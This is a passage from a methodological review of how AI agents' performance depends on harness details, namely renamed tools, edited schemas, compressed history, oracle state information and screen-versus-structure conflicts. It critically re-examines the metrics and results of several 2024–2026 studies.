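PIPE also changes more than the names in some environments. Gu and colleagues say that each action keeps its description, but in TextCraft the description consists largely of the names. The original prompt says that the agent can get an object from the inventory, while the version with symbols says that it can "z1 an object (ingredients) from the z2 or the environment", and z2 replaces "inventory" even where it is an ordinary noun. A careful reader can still work this out, and GPT-5 mini solved 95% of the tasks before the change and 94% after. The untrained Gemma3-4B fell from 42% to 24%, although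 it scored 43% with synonyms, so the symbols made the same instructions much harder for a small model to use. The trained Gemma3-4B fell by 14 points, which would have looked like reliance if the untrained copy had not fallen by 18.

In AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, PIPE changes the labels that mark the two parts of each reply, from THOUGHT and ACTION to THINK and MOVE or to symbols. It renames no tools, so the results there concern reply format. They are also rough, probably because few tasks were run. Gu and colleagues list 50 tasks, but 50 tasks can't produce a score such as 45%, and every score is a multiple of 5, so they probably ran 20. GPT-4o mini's fall from 45% to 25% with the new labels would then be a difference of four tasks.

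### Offering the old and new names together

Gu and colleagues also have a metric that doesn't use success. They give the agent both names for every action, say that the two do the same thing, and count how often it uses each. To cancel out any preference for whichever name comes first, they run every task twice with the order reversed. The metric is called Interface Reliance:

IR = exp( (1/K) × Σ log( (old + α) / (new + α) ) )

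K is the number of tasks. For each task, "old" and "new" are the numbers of calls using the old and new names, and α is a small constant, normally 1, that prevents division by zero. The formula is the geometric mean of the per-task ratios. A value of 1 means no overall preference, and a value above 1 means the agent favours the old names.

The geometric mean keeps a single long task from dominating the average. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls with old names in one task and a single call with a new name in another. The ratios are 21/1 = 21 and 1/2 = 0.5. Their geometric mean is 3.2, compared with an ordinary average of 10.75.

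Large IR values are easy to misread because they partly measure task length. An agent that never uses a new name gets an IR of 2 on a task with one call and 21 on a task with 20 calls. On AgentBench's ALFWorld, AgentLM-13B has an IR of 15.5, which rises to 29.8 with α = 0.5 and falls to 8.3 with α = 2. An agent that made 14 or 15 calls per task, all with the old names, would get almost exactly those three numbers. So the 15.5 most likely means that AgentLM-13B always used the old names, not that it used them about 15 times as often as the new ones.

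On WebShop, the two metrics lead to opposite conclusions. AgentLM-13B's score drops sharply when its old action names are replaced, as the table above shows. AgentLM-70B's score falls from 50.2 to 2.3 with synonyms and to 0 with symbols. But the two agents' IR values are 1.00 and 0.93, so neither favours the old names when both old and new names are available.

One possible reason is that an agent can get an IR of 1 without being able to use both names. An agent that always copies whichever name comes first gets 1 because the two orders cancel. An agent that makes no valid calls also gets 1, since (0 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 1. AgentLM-13B's IR on WebShop is 1.00 for all three settings of α, which is consistent with either of these cases or with an even split between the names. The number of calls under each order would show which it is.

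When the prompt gives both names, an agent can read that "select" is another name for "click" and use what it learned about clicking, even while it writes "select". It loses that link when the prompt gives only "select". When Zheng and colleagues put explicit aliases beside unfamiliar tool names, GPT-5.4 mini went from solving 21 of 30 tasks to solving all 30. A metric that needs both names in the prompt may therefore remove the problem it is meant to detect.

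The failure may also have little to do with choosing names. In one of the database transcripts, an AgentBench agent ran no query, replied with a column heading, then invented more user questions and answered them. Training seems to have made the agent's overall behavior depend on a familiar prompt, which counting names wouldn't detect.

The metrics can also disagree in the other direction, because an agent may prefer a name it can easily do without. On AgentBench's operating-system tasks, the untrained GPT-3.5 has an IR of 2.72, which shows a clear preference for names such as "bash" over the synonyms. With only the synonyms available, it scored 34.7%, compared with 34% before.

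### Names that lead to stored information

Some agents read a tool's name in the prompt and also use it to look up records of what happened before. For these agents, renaming the tool can remove real information.

*TabAgent* (Levy, Shlomov and colleagues, 2026) replaces one of an agent's calls to a large language model with a small classifier that ranks the available tools. The classifier is trained on the agent's own successful runs. It receives each tool's name, description and parameters, along with facts from those runs, such as whether the tool has appeared alongside other tools in similar situations. All the classifiers tested did badly without those facts, when they received only the text of the task and the tool.

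If the system files such statistics under the tool's name, a renamed tool starts with none, so the classifier has less to go on even if the description is word for word the same. A fair test of whether the classifier depends on the word itself would copy the old statistics to the new name. Otherwise, the test combines an unfamiliar word with missing statistics, which may well cause most of the drop in performance. Levy and colleagues can refit the classifier on new runs in about 45 seconds, so real users could quickly rebuild the statistics once the agent had worked with the new names for a while.

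If an agent has a memory of past runs, researchers who rename its tools also need to decide whether to change the names in that memory.

### Rewriting descriptions and deleting fields

*ToolRobustBench* is useful for judging the difficulty of new names because Zheng and colleagues wrote the tools themselves. The seven models they tested can't have been trained on these exact tools, although they may have been trained on many similar ones. On average, the models succeeded on 97.9% of the unedited tasks, 93.0% with new tool names and 92.7% with more abstract descriptions. Making neighbouring tools look alike seems to have lowered success somewhat more, to about 90%, a figure implied by the average for all three edits. So capable models do about 5 points worse without a helpful name, and training on the old names can't explain the drop.

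The losses also grow as the edits get stronger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on every task with the mildest edits to names and descriptions, such as a readable alias, and on 93.1% with the strongest.

Removing parts of a tool's output did far more harm. When Zheng and colleagues deleted fields or cut evidence short, success fell to 14.2%. To check whether this was information loss, they had a person judge 60 edited outputs. The person could recover the answer at least partly from all 20 lightly edited outputs, 14 of 20 moderately edited ones and 7 of 20 heavily edited ones.

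Zheng and colleagues conclude that the failures don't come from systematically unrecoverable tasks. That is reasonable for the light edits but hard to accept for the heavy ones, where the person couldn't recover even part of the answer in 13 of 20 cases. Recovering part of an answer also wouldn't be enough, since the benchmark gives no partial credit. The models' results support this distinction between light and heavy edits. At least one model solved 23 of the 48 lightly edited tasks, but only 1 of the 48 heavily edited ones.

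An edit that removes little information can still do harm if it adds something false. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) edits one of an agent's inputs at a time and checks that the task still has a solution. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, it sorts 67 edits to tool schemas by type.

| Edit to the tool schema | Edits tested | Drop in success | Net tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false description | 19 | 21.1 points | 4 |
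| A changed list of allowed values | 6 | 16.7 points | 1 |
| An extra tool that doesn't exist | 23 | 4.3 points | 1 |
| A missing tool | 19 | 5.3 points | 1 |

In one case, a false description claims that a file-reading tool works only with certain types of file. Xu and colleagues suggest that such an edit is harmful because the tool still runs and no error appears, whereas an agent soon notices a missing tool and finds a way around it. The explanation is sensible, but little data supports it. The last column, calculated from their percentages, shows a contrast of four tasks against one, and the groups contain different tasks.

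In a study of reliance, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Deleting a whole tool may not lower the best attainable success rate if another tool can do the same job. Changing one sentence of a tool's description can mislead even an agent that doesn't particularly rely on the old wording.

### What a harness rewrite changes

A harness rewrite usually makes several such edits at once. The harness versions in *Harness Scaling* (Bai et al.) all use the same environment, but they don't all give the agent the same help. The paper nevertheless describes them as ways to carry out the same task.

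| Part of the harness | Changed versions | Possible effect apart from format |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The same rules inside a product description or a story | Harder to find the rules |
| Tools | Related or meaningless names, plus extra tools that don't work | Lost cues and more wrong choices |
| Observations | Tool output with added metadata | More text to read |
| History | A summary and the last few turns | Lost facts, if the summary omits them |
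| Workflow | Rules such as planning before acting | Fewer steps left for the task |

The names change together with the extra, broken tools, so if an agent does worse with meaningless names, the cause may be the names, the broken tools, or both. Shortening the history is the change most likely to actually remove information. Its effect depends on what the summary keeps and whether the agent can look up what was left out.

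Even so, the paper's main result holds up well. The two trained copies started with almost the same score, so the conclusion is the same whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the starting score. On the 18 new harnesses, the copy with varied training lost 1.0 point, and the copy trained on one harness lost 10.7 points more than that.

The reference agent here has practised with the changes, so the comparison differs from PIPE's. An untrained reference measures how hard the new format is without special preparation, while a practised one measures how much of the drop training can prevent. The 10.7 points therefore include both reliance on the original harness and any extraction difficulty that practice overcomes. Using an untrained reference would require its scores on both the old and new harnesses, but the main results give the untrained model's score only on the new ones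 (34.8%).

The 1.0-point loss also suggests that the new harnesses left out little that these agents needed. But it is an average over 18 harnesses, so a gain from something like a helpful planning rule could have offset a loss from shortened history. Separate averages for the harnesses with full and shortened history would show whether this happened.

Rewriting a prompt can also remove advice. In *CHART*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent that can send up to five searches at once, and measured how often it sent more than one in a turn. Their 33 system prompts all set the same task, but some recommend searching in parallel and others never mention it.

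| Agent | On the one training prompt | On prompts that suggest parallel search | On prompts that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63% | 37% | 5% |
| Trained on one prompt | 91% | 45% | 2% |

Much of the trained agent's fall from 91% to 2% comes from losing the advice, since the untrained agent also fell, from 63% to 5%, with the same change of prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe the trained agent's behaviour as tied to its training prompt, but they picked a training prompt on which the untrained model already searched in parallel fairly often, so other prompts were likely to look worse by comparison.

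The change from training on each kind of prompt is more informative. Training raised parallel searching by 28 points on the training prompt and by 8 points on prompts that suggest searching in parallel, and lowered it by 3 points on other prompts. Most of what the agent learned was therefore specific to the training prompt.

The missing advice wasn't information the agent needed about its environment. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 further prompts that state how many searches the agent may send per turn but don't recommend a strategy. With these prompts, one of their agents, trained on a changing set of three prompts at a time, searched in parallel on 89% of turns. An agent can therefore search in parallel without being advised to.

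Losing the behaviour also had little effect on accuracy. On those 12 prompts, the agent that searched in parallel on 89% of turns answered 51.3% of the questions correctly. Another agent, trained on three fixed prompts, searched in parallel on only 2% of turns and answered 49.6% correctly. Measuring how often the agents search in parallel would therefore show a much larger gap between them than measuring their accuracy.

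### Rules for the reply

A harness can also prescribe the format of the model's answer, and researchers disagree about whether this makes reasoning harder. In 2024, the paper *Let Me Speak Freely?* reported that language models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, a common notation for structured data. The company .txt, which makes software for structured output, objected that the prompts for the structured and free-form answers didn't match. If so, the comparison changed two things at once, which is also the weakness of a swap from an accessibility tree to HTML.

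A change of format can also change the order of the fields. A language model writes its output from beginning to end, so if the answer field comes before the reasoning field, the model must answer before it has written any reasoning. It may then do badly on a maths problem even if it has no difficulty with JSON itself. Researchers can test this by reversing the two fields, which keeps the syntax and the requested content the same.

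## What does giving the agent the true state show?

When a swap lowers an agent's success, researchers can tell the agent the facts it may be missing and see whether its success recovers. To do this, they supply an oracle observation, which states the true environment state relevant to the task. They usually take it from the simulator's or website's records, so the agent doesn't have to find the facts in a picture or a long page.

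If the agent recovers when given the true state, it can use the facts once it has them, so the drop came from not getting them. If it doesn't recover, the problem may be in planning or aiming, or the oracle that supplies the state may be badly made.

### What a recovery leaves open

In the earlier example, an agent solved 80 of 100 tasks from screenshots and 56 from an accessibility tree without colours. Suppose the researchers add a line to the tree for each colour task, such as "Orders 17 and 42 are red", and the agent solves 80 again. In this case, the loss of colour information caused the drop to 56.

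But the scores could be the same if the tree did give the colours and the agent failed because of extraction difficulty or format reliance. The added line lets the agent skip the failed step in either case, just as it does when the colours are missing.

An oracle therefore shows whether the agent failed to get a fact or failed to use it. To learn why the agent didn't get the fact, researchers have to check whether the swapped observation contained it. If it did, they still need to test other agents to tell whether the fact was hard to extract or the agent relied on the original format or modality.

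They should also test the oracle with the original format. Suppose the same lines raise the agent's success with screenshots from 80 to 86, because it sometimes misread the colours there too. The gap between the formats is then 24 points without the lines and 6 with them, so the lines closed only 18 points, and something else has to explain the other 6.

### Replacing, adding and restoring

Researchers can give an agent the true state in several ways, and each answers a different question. The example would have these options after the swap.

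| Design | What the agent receives | What its score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | A list of all the relevant facts, without the tree | How well the agent does when it has neither format to read |
| Add | The tree and the full list | How well it does with the facts while it still has the tree to cope with |
| Restore | The tree and the colour of each row | How much of the drop comes from the missing colours |

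Restoring best suits a study of format swaps because it undoes one loss at a time. But it requires knowing what the swap removed, and an inventory of the two formats may miss something. Replacing can also remove the element IDs that the agent needs to click.

### Deleting history and putting facts back

The most detailed restoration experiment concerns an agent's history. Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, gave agents ten connected tasks in a simulated project and 24 turns to finish them. Some tasks must wait for other tasks or for a resource that is in use, and the agent learns some of these rules only when an attempt fails. Three of its tools look up information and a fourth attempts a task, and it can call several tools in one turn.

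Before each turn, a program deleted the oldest part of the history and kept about a fifth, so the deleted facts were absent from the history, not just hard to find. Liu then restored some of them in a message at the end of the shortened history. One version restored facts that the agent could look up again, such as which tasks depend on which. Another restored facts that had existed only in the deleted history, such as why an earlier attempt had failed.

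These are the averages for DeepSeek-V4-Flash over ten simulated projects.

| What the agent received | Tasks completed | Tool calls per project |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 86% | 38.8 |
| Shortened history | 66% | 72.9 |
| Shortened history and history-only facts | 78% | 69.0 |
| Shortened history and facts it could look up | 80% | 35.8 |
| Full history and history-only facts | 85% | 32.1 |

Deleting history added 34.1 calls. Restoring the facts that the agent could look up removed 37.1 calls, while restoring the facts found only in the history removed 3.9. The agent had apparently spent the extra calls looking up things it had already been told. A separate set of runs supports this: shortening the history raised look-ups from 22.2 to 55.1 but left attempts at tasks almost unchanged.

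The table better fits Liu's simpler explanation, that the agent looked up the facts it no longer had because it had no other way to get them back. Liu also suggests that losing the history-only facts makes the agent look up everything else again as a precaution. That doesn't fit the table well, because restoring those facts should then have stopped most of the extra look-up calls, but about 30 of the 34 remained.

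The two kinds of facts restored task completion about equally, recovering 12 and 14 of the 20 lost points. Those gains add up to more than the loss, so they probably overlap, but Liu didn't test both kinds together. The figures are rough, since each comes from 100 tasks and the same shortened-history condition gave 72% in another batch.

The last row of the table is a check that adding the message doesn't change the results by itself. Liu calls the message harmless because the completion rate hardly changed. But the agent made 6.7 fewer calls than with the full history alone, a larger reduction than the same message produced with the shortened history. So the message helps even when no information is missing, perhaps because it gathers scattered facts in one place. The message with facts that the agent could look up may have helped in the same way, but Liu didn't test it with the full history.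 Some of the 37.1-call reduction it produced may therefore come from organizing the facts rather than restoring missing ones.

Measuring reliance by success alone can hide a loss of task information. GPT-5.5 completed 80% of tasks with the full history and 85% with the shortened one, a raw drop of −5 points, but its look-ups tripled from 21.0 to 63.9. The swap had removed facts that the agent needed, but the agent could recover them within the turn limit.

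Liu also tested whether any text in the right format would have the same effect as true facts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash received a short summary of the deleted history and made 20.4 look-ups when the summary was true. When Liu replaced the facts the agent could look up with invented tasks and resources, the agent made 31.9 look-ups, about 18% more than with no summary. The format, position and length limit were the same, so the content must have made the difference. Liu acknowledges that part of the increase may come from the agent checking the strange names. With a much smaller summary, true and invented facts led to nearly the same number of look-ups.

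Deleting history didn't increase look-ups in ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores. Liu's explanation is that an agent there can usually observe the relevant state again directly. The test is weak, however, because the agent completed only 10% of the tasks even with its full history, so it may have had few useful facts to forget.

### Putting a picture's contents into words

In *MMCL-Bench*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) used oracles to find out why models fail at tasks they have to learn from pictures. In each task, the model must learn a rule or procedure, for example from diagrams of a modified board game, and apply it to a new image. A response passes only if it meets every item on a checklist.

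The oracle test covers only 24 of the benchmark's 102 tasks, mostly synthetic ones whose pictures could be put into words without changing the task. The model was GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| What the model received | Tasks passed | Pass rate | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 9 of 24 | 37.5% | 79.3% |
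| Only the new image, without the teaching material | 0 of 24 | 0% | 41.4% |
| Original images, with the new image also described in text | 15 of 24 | 62.5% | 85.0% |
| The same, with the teaching material also in text | 18 of 24 | 75.0% | 89.3% |
| Text only | 18 of 24 | 75.0% | 87.1% |

Describing the new image in text let the model pass six more tasks, so it could apply many of the rules once it knew what was in the picture. Putting the teaching material into text added three more. If a change in either direction were equally likely, six changes would all go the same way about 3% of the time and three changes 25% of the time. The gain from describing the new image is therefore fairly good evidence, while the further gain could easily be luck. (The evidence is weaker for both if some tasks went from pass to fail.)

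The pass rate also makes the effect look larger than it was. It rose by 25 points when the model received the description of the new image, but the share of checklist items met rose by only 5.7 points. A single misread coordinate can make the model fail a whole task, so fixing a few small errors can produce many more passes.

Six tasks still failed when everything was in text, so trouble reading pictures can't explain those failures. Chen and colleagues attribute some of them to long sequences of updates the model has to work through, and a few to strict wording in the checklist.

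If the original images contained everything the model needed, as intended, the gains suggest that it had trouble extracting the information. But Chen and colleagues point out that large images may be shrunk or compressed before the model processes them, which can remove fine detail. In that case, the oracle supplied facts that were missing from the images the model received.

In a better test of this, they told the model which page of an assembly manual to look at when it had to match a half-built object to the right step. A page number adds nothing to what the page shows, so an improvement suggests that the model could read the page but had trouble finding it. The share of checklist items met rose from 59.0% to 70.5%, though no task passed in either condition. However, the hint also gives away part of the task, because the model is supposed to find the right step itself.

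The text versions in the main test also left the model with less to do. Chen and colleagues gathered the relevant evidence into a cleaner text instead of simply transcribing the images, so they had already decided what was relevant. The gain from 37.5% to 75.0% therefore includes help with selecting and organizing evidence as well as with reading it. It also can't be generalized to the whole benchmark, where the same model passed 26.5% of the tasks.

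### When true information doesn't help

*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared pictures with text on four kinds of puzzle that can be drawn with keyboard characters. GPT-5 did much better with text on most of them, often solving three to four times as many puzzles. With text, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one kind, got worse on another and changed little on the other two. Two open models struggled with both formats.

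In one puzzle, Matchstick Equation, every model did better with the picture than with the text. The text version drew the digits as large shapes made of many characters, with irregular spacing. Wang and colleagues think this distorted the digits, and language models are known to have trouble with such shapes. The models still had to recognize each digit from its shape, because the text version didn't state the digits directly. If the researchers had tested only this puzzle, they might have concluded that seeing wasn't a problem for GPT-5.

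Wang and colleagues also showed models the finished picture at the start of five puzzles. This helped on average, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on two of the five, often stopping before they had solved the puzzle. To find out why, the researchers showed Gemini 100 pairs of starting and finished pictures and asked whether the two looked exactly the same. It wrongly answered yes for 80% of pairs from the Zoom-In Puzzle and 57% from Matchstick Equation, compared with 18%, 2% and 0% for the other three. Although the finished pictures were accurate, a model that can't distinguish them from the starting pictures may stop at once because the puzzle already looks solved.

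A finished picture also tests something different from a description of the current state, because it shows the model the goal. When the picture helps, the model may have seen the puzzle correctly but had trouble working out the solution.

Before adding an oracle, researchers should check what the agent already receives as text. In VisGym, agents normally get a message when a move is invalid, for example because they have hit a wall. When Wang and colleagues removed these messages from four tasks, the average success of all four models fell, although the images still showed whether anything had moved. A swap from text to images that drops such messages may therefore lower success for reasons that have little to do with how the page or puzzle looks.

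A model given an oracle can do worse when pictures are added. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models as judges of recorded runs through small grid worlds. In each of 98 matched groups, the judge sees a successful run, works out the task type and exact goal, and decides whether another run succeeded. The joint score counts a judgment as correct only if all three answers are right.

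| Model | Pictures | Facts about the state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.320 | 0.820 | 0.765 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.347 | 0.895 | 0.929 |

Both models did much better when given the facts. Adding the pictures back then helped Gemini but hurt GPT-5.4. The extra pictures could never hurt a perfect judge, which could ignore them, so GPT-5.4's drop must come from how it handles the added evidence.

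An oracle score isn't a safe upper bound, though researchers often treat it as one, as Chen and colleagues do with theirs. GPT-5.4 did better with the facts alone and Gemini did better in the combined condition, so a study that tested only one condition would have underestimated one of the models.

GPT-5.4's drop is fairly small. The scores are consistent with 294 judgments, three for each group, which means GPT-5.4 made 16 fewer correct judgments with the pictures. Most of the drop was in identifying the task and its goal. On another measure, how often the judge accepts a successful run and also rejects its failed counterpart, GPT-5.4 scored 0.765 with or without the pictures. Even its large gain from the facts may not carry over to other settings. When Zhang and colleagues accounted for the groups coming from only nine environments, the confidence interval for that gain included zero.

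### A perfect reader of switches

It is easier to see what an oracle could establish when a task depends on a single fact. *See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on phone screenshots with instructions such as "turn on notifications". The agent should click if the switch is off and report that the task is complete if it is already on, but the agents tended to click in both cases.

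Suppose a perfect annotator tells the agent whether each switch is on. If the agent stops clicking switches that are already in the right position, it had trouble reading them. If it keeps clicking them, it may be clicking out of habit or failing to compare the switch with the instruction.

The annotator wouldn't help an agent that knows it should click but clicks in the wrong place. GPT-5 and the two other commercial models that Wu and colleagues tested chose to click nearly every time a click was needed, but only about 20% of their clicks landed on the right spot. Most of their failures to change a switch would remain even if they always knew its state.

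Wu and colleagues argue that using an annotator is paradoxical, because one that could read switches reliably might as well do the whole task. This is a good reason not to build an annotator into a product, but it doesn't apply to an experiment, where the annotation can come from records that no agent would normally have.

Those records do have to be right. The datasets behind this benchmark lacked reliable structural data, so Wu and colleagues had two models label the switches and kept only the labels on which they agreed. When they checked 200 of these by hand, 91% of the on/off labels were correct. An annotator that used these labels would be wrong about roughly one switch in eleven, and an agent that followed the annotator would lose points as a result.

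### Deciding what the oracle may say

An oracle can be accurate and still give away too much. If the annotator says "the switch is on", the agent still has to compare that with its instruction. Saying "the switch already matches the instruction" does the comparison for it, and saying "no click is needed" gives the agent the answer.

An oracle can also reveal too little or help for the wrong reason. In these invented examples, the agent must cancel all red orders worth more than $50 after a swap to a tree without colours.

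| Fault | What the oracle says | What researchers might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| It leaks the answer | "Cancel orders 17 and 42" | The agent can do the whole task once it knows the colours |
| It does part of the reasoning | "Orders over $50: 17, 23, 42. Red orders: 17, 31, 42" | The agent can pick out the expensive orders itself |
| It omits a needed fact | The colours on the first page of orders only | Missing colours weren't the problem |
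| It uses the agent's favourite format | All the order details again, in the style of the agent's training data | The agent recovered only because it learned the colours |

Writing the oracle in a format the agent knows well is a particular problem for a study of reliance. If the agent recovers because the format is familiar, the recovery is evidence of format reliance, but the researchers will probably report it as information loss. They can check by writing the same facts in two styles, one of them unfamiliar to the agent.

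To prevent leaks, researchers can use an allowlist, which names the only kinds of facts the oracle may state. Zhang and colleagues' allowlist permits selected facts that a viewer could observe in the run. It excludes the exact goal, the correct verdict, the reward, and the fields that record whether the run succeeded or had ended. An allowlist is safer than a list of forbidden facts because a simulator may store dozens of fields, and researchers can easily overlook one that reveals the answer.

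For a format swap, the allowlist should contain only facts that the original format showed and the new one lacks. In the example, that means the colour of each row. If the researchers also included the contents of a closed menu, the agent could have more information than it had from the screenshot, and its success could rise above the original level. They should also write the list before seeing any results, so they can't keep adding facts until the agent recovers.

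An allowlist can still include facts that are harmless separately but give the answer together. If the task is to reach a particular square, the agent's final position and the target's position show whether it succeeded. A viewer could make the same comparison from the picture, so stating both positions may be fair, but it leaves the judge very little to do. An allowlist can also leave out facts needed for the task. Researchers can test for this by asking a person, or a program written for the task, to solve it with only the new format and the oracle.

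Another useful comparison is between the oracle and text that looks similar but contains no useful information. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in grid puzzles where one model plans and another acts. When the planner set an impossible step, GPT-5.6-sol, as the acting model, handed it back only 0.4% of the time. With relevant facts about the puzzle, it did so 94.5% of the time. The rate was 0.1% with facts in the same format but with random values, and 0.4% with irrelevant text of the same length, so neither the format nor the extra length explains the improvement.

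These controls don't measure how much reasoning the facts already contained. Li and colleagues' format for describing the puzzle can include whether the conditions for an action are met, and a statement that a box can't move is close to an instruction to hand the step back. The facts in this test also came from another model, Claude Opus 5, rather than the simulator. In a separate test on whole puzzles, true facts from the simulator raised the success rate of GPT-5.6-sol and a second model, GPT-5.6-terra, from 47.2% to 84.1%. That gain is large enough to show that the pair often failed because they lacked facts about the puzzle, but its size depends on how much reasoning those facts already contained.

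## Which source does an agent follow when screen and structure disagree?

Oracles add facts and format swaps often remove them, so both can change how much information the agent has. A conflict test gives the agent both a screenshot and the page's structure, as HTML or an accessibility tree, with a value changed in one of them. If the agent answers with the changed value, it followed the source containing that value.

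In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang and colleagues found that models often follow the structure even when they can read the screen. Whether that is a mistake depends on how often each source is wrong in practice, which the test doesn't measure.

### One changed value

In one test case, or probe, a control on a web page reads "Reservations", and the researchers edit its entry in the structure to read "Budget Truck". The model has to choose between the two values. A program compares its answer with both, so no other model is needed to judge it.

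Each probe can appear in several conditions.

| Condition | Screenshot | Structure | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Reservations | Reservations | Whether the model can answer at all |
| Structure swap | Reservations | Budget Truck | Which source it follows |
| Pixel swap | Budget Truck | Reservations | Whether it notices a change on the screen |
| Re-render | Reservations, redrawn | Reservations | Whether redrawing alone changes the answer |
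| Image only | Reservations | None | Whether it can read the screen |
| Structure only | None | Present | Whether it can read the structure |
| No evidence | Target covered | None | What it guesses |
| Natural conflict | As found | As found | Which source it follows without any edit |

Of the 735 probes, 230 have edited conflicts: 120 about text on web pages, 50 about phone widgets and 60 about desktop graphics. Another 225 have unedited conflicts from 38 live websites, and 250 are about possible "ghost" elements on phones, which are in the structure but not on the screen. The last 30 use visible phone controls to check that models can see them.

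Two annotators, who saw only the screenshots, checked the intended answers and agreed with each other on 88% of the probes. According to the paper's limitations section, the annotators were models for the expanded groups of probes, which probably include the live websites. People checked the ghost elements.

### The Perception-Fusion Gap

The main metric is the Perception-Fusion Gap, or PFG. It counts only the probes that a model answers correctly from the image alone:

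PFG = probes read correctly from the image but answered from the structure under conflict / all probes read correctly from the image

Suppose a model reads eight of ten probes correctly from the image. When the screen and structure disagree, it gives the structure's value on five of those eight and on both of the others. Its PFG is 5/8, or about 0.63, although it followed the structure on seven of the ten probes. The metric excludes the two misread probes because relying on the structure is reasonable when the model can't read the screen.

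GPT-5.4's published rates imply that it read 111 of the 120 web-text probes correctly from the image. It followed the structure on 57 of those 111 (a PFG of 0.51) and on all nine that it misread.

| Model | Correct when both sources agree | Correct from the image alone | PFG | PFG after the crop check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 93% | 0.51 | – |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 92% | 0.69 | – |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 98% | 90% | 0.57 | – |
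| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98% | 86% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | – | 85% | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| InternVL3-8B | 98% | 89% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | – | 92% | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The PFG is above zero for every model, even allowing for several probes coming from the same website.

The conflict test and the removal test measure different things. Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses about 12 points when the structure is removed, the largest loss among the five models with both scores, but it has the smallest PFG. InternVL3-8B loses only 9 points and has the largest PFG. A model can follow the structure over the screen when it has both and still perform well without the structure. Similarly, Interface Reliance can show that an agent favors old tool names it doesn't need.

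### Could the models read the screen?

When a probe has two options, a model that can't read the screen will still guess right about half the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 14% of the probes wrong from the image, so perhaps it guessed another 14% correctly. If it followed the structure on all of those lucky guesses, its PFG on the probes it could read would be about 0.16 instead of 0.30. The same correction lowers InternVL3-8B's PFG only from 0.75 to about 0.71.

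A model might also work out the answer from the rest of the page without reading the target. To test this, Zhang and colleagues showed the four open models a tight crop of the target with no structure. The models got 91% to 93% right, and every model's PFG on those probes was within 6 points of its original value. With the same allowance for guessing, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's PFG on those probes is about 0.29.

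The crop check may overstate how much text the models could read during the conflict, when they had to read the full screenshot. All four models read the crops more accurately than the full screenshots, so some of the text may have been legible only in the crop. It would be safer to count only the probes that a model read correctly in both.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the changed value itself caused the wrong answers. Inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they zeroed the numbers representing that value's words in the structure. On web text, this switched the answer to the screen's value in 63% of the cases where the model had followed the structure. Zeroing the same number of random words in the structure did so in 3%. The effect also appeared in OS-Atlas-7B (56% against 5%) and InternVL3-8B (30% against 8%).

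The changed value therefore often decided the answer. But once it is gone, only the screen provides the target's text, so the switch doesn't show that the model had been wrong to trust the structure.

The rate at which GPT-5.4 followed the structure changed by at most 3 points when the structure was pruned or serialized differently. Putting the image first cut that rate on web text from 55% to 24%. A PFG therefore describes a model with a particular prompt.

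### Conflicts from live websites

The 225 live-site conflicts fall into three kinds. In the first, an element's accessibility label differs from the text on the screen, and in the second, its title attribute does. In the third, the structure is out of date because a ticker, clock or counter changed while the crawler waited between saving the structure and taking the screenshot.

After the annotators' check, 182 cases remained. The four open models followed a differing label or title at most 8% of the time. When the structure was out of date, they followed its old value far more often: 38% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 45% for OS-Atlas-7B, 76% for Qwen3-VL-30B and 88% for InternVL3-8B.

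This is good evidence that the models don't just copy what the structure contains. A label such as "Open account menu" describes a button but isn't necessarily its visible text, and the models seem to distinguish the two. They do worse when the structure contains an outdated value for what they have to report.

The old-value results come from only 42 cases on 11 sites. Nobody edited those pages. The crawler's delay created the conflicts, so these cases don't show how often an agent's own harness would produce them. The screenshot and the structure also may not show which of the two is newer.

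The ghost elements are a second kind of unedited conflict. Two people confirmed that 114 of the 250 candidates from the CLAY dataset were absent from the screen. Three of the four models classified these absent elements as visible 75% to 99% of the time, while Qwen3-VL-30B did so 19% of the time.

Counting only the cases that a model read correctly means little in this test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B noticed that the element was missing in 45% of the image-only cases, which is no better than guessing. InternVL3-8B's result is more convincing because it noticed 77% of the absences from the image, then changed its answer on 93% of those when it also had the structure.

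### Icons and widget types

The effect is weaker when models must identify the type of object on the screen. In the phone-widget test, the altered structure falsely described an icon, image or switch as a text label. GPT-5.4 followed the screen on 96% of these, compared with 45% on web text. Four other general models did so on 80% to 98%. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano at 42% and OS-Atlas-7B at 40%.

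Results for desktop graphics are harder to interpret because many toolbar buttons have both an icon and text. On the 46 of 60 probes where both annotators confirmed the intended answer, GPT-5.4 followed the structure 13% of the time, compared with 32% on the full set. OS-Atlas-7B followed it 98% of the time on both sets.

OS-Atlas-7B was trained to act on written lists of screen elements, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that such training makes a model follow structure. If so, that would be format reliance. But the evidence is weak, because they didn't run the same test on Qwen2-VL-7B, the model that OS-Atlas-7B was trained from. On web text, OS-Atlas-7B also followed the structure less than Qwen3-VL-30B did.

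### Is it a mistake to follow the structure?

Counting only correctly read probes rules out one form of information loss, because the screenshot contained the value and the model could usually read it. It doesn't show that the model should have trusted the screenshot. The benchmark defines the screen as correct, but the models weren't told in their prompt which source to trust.

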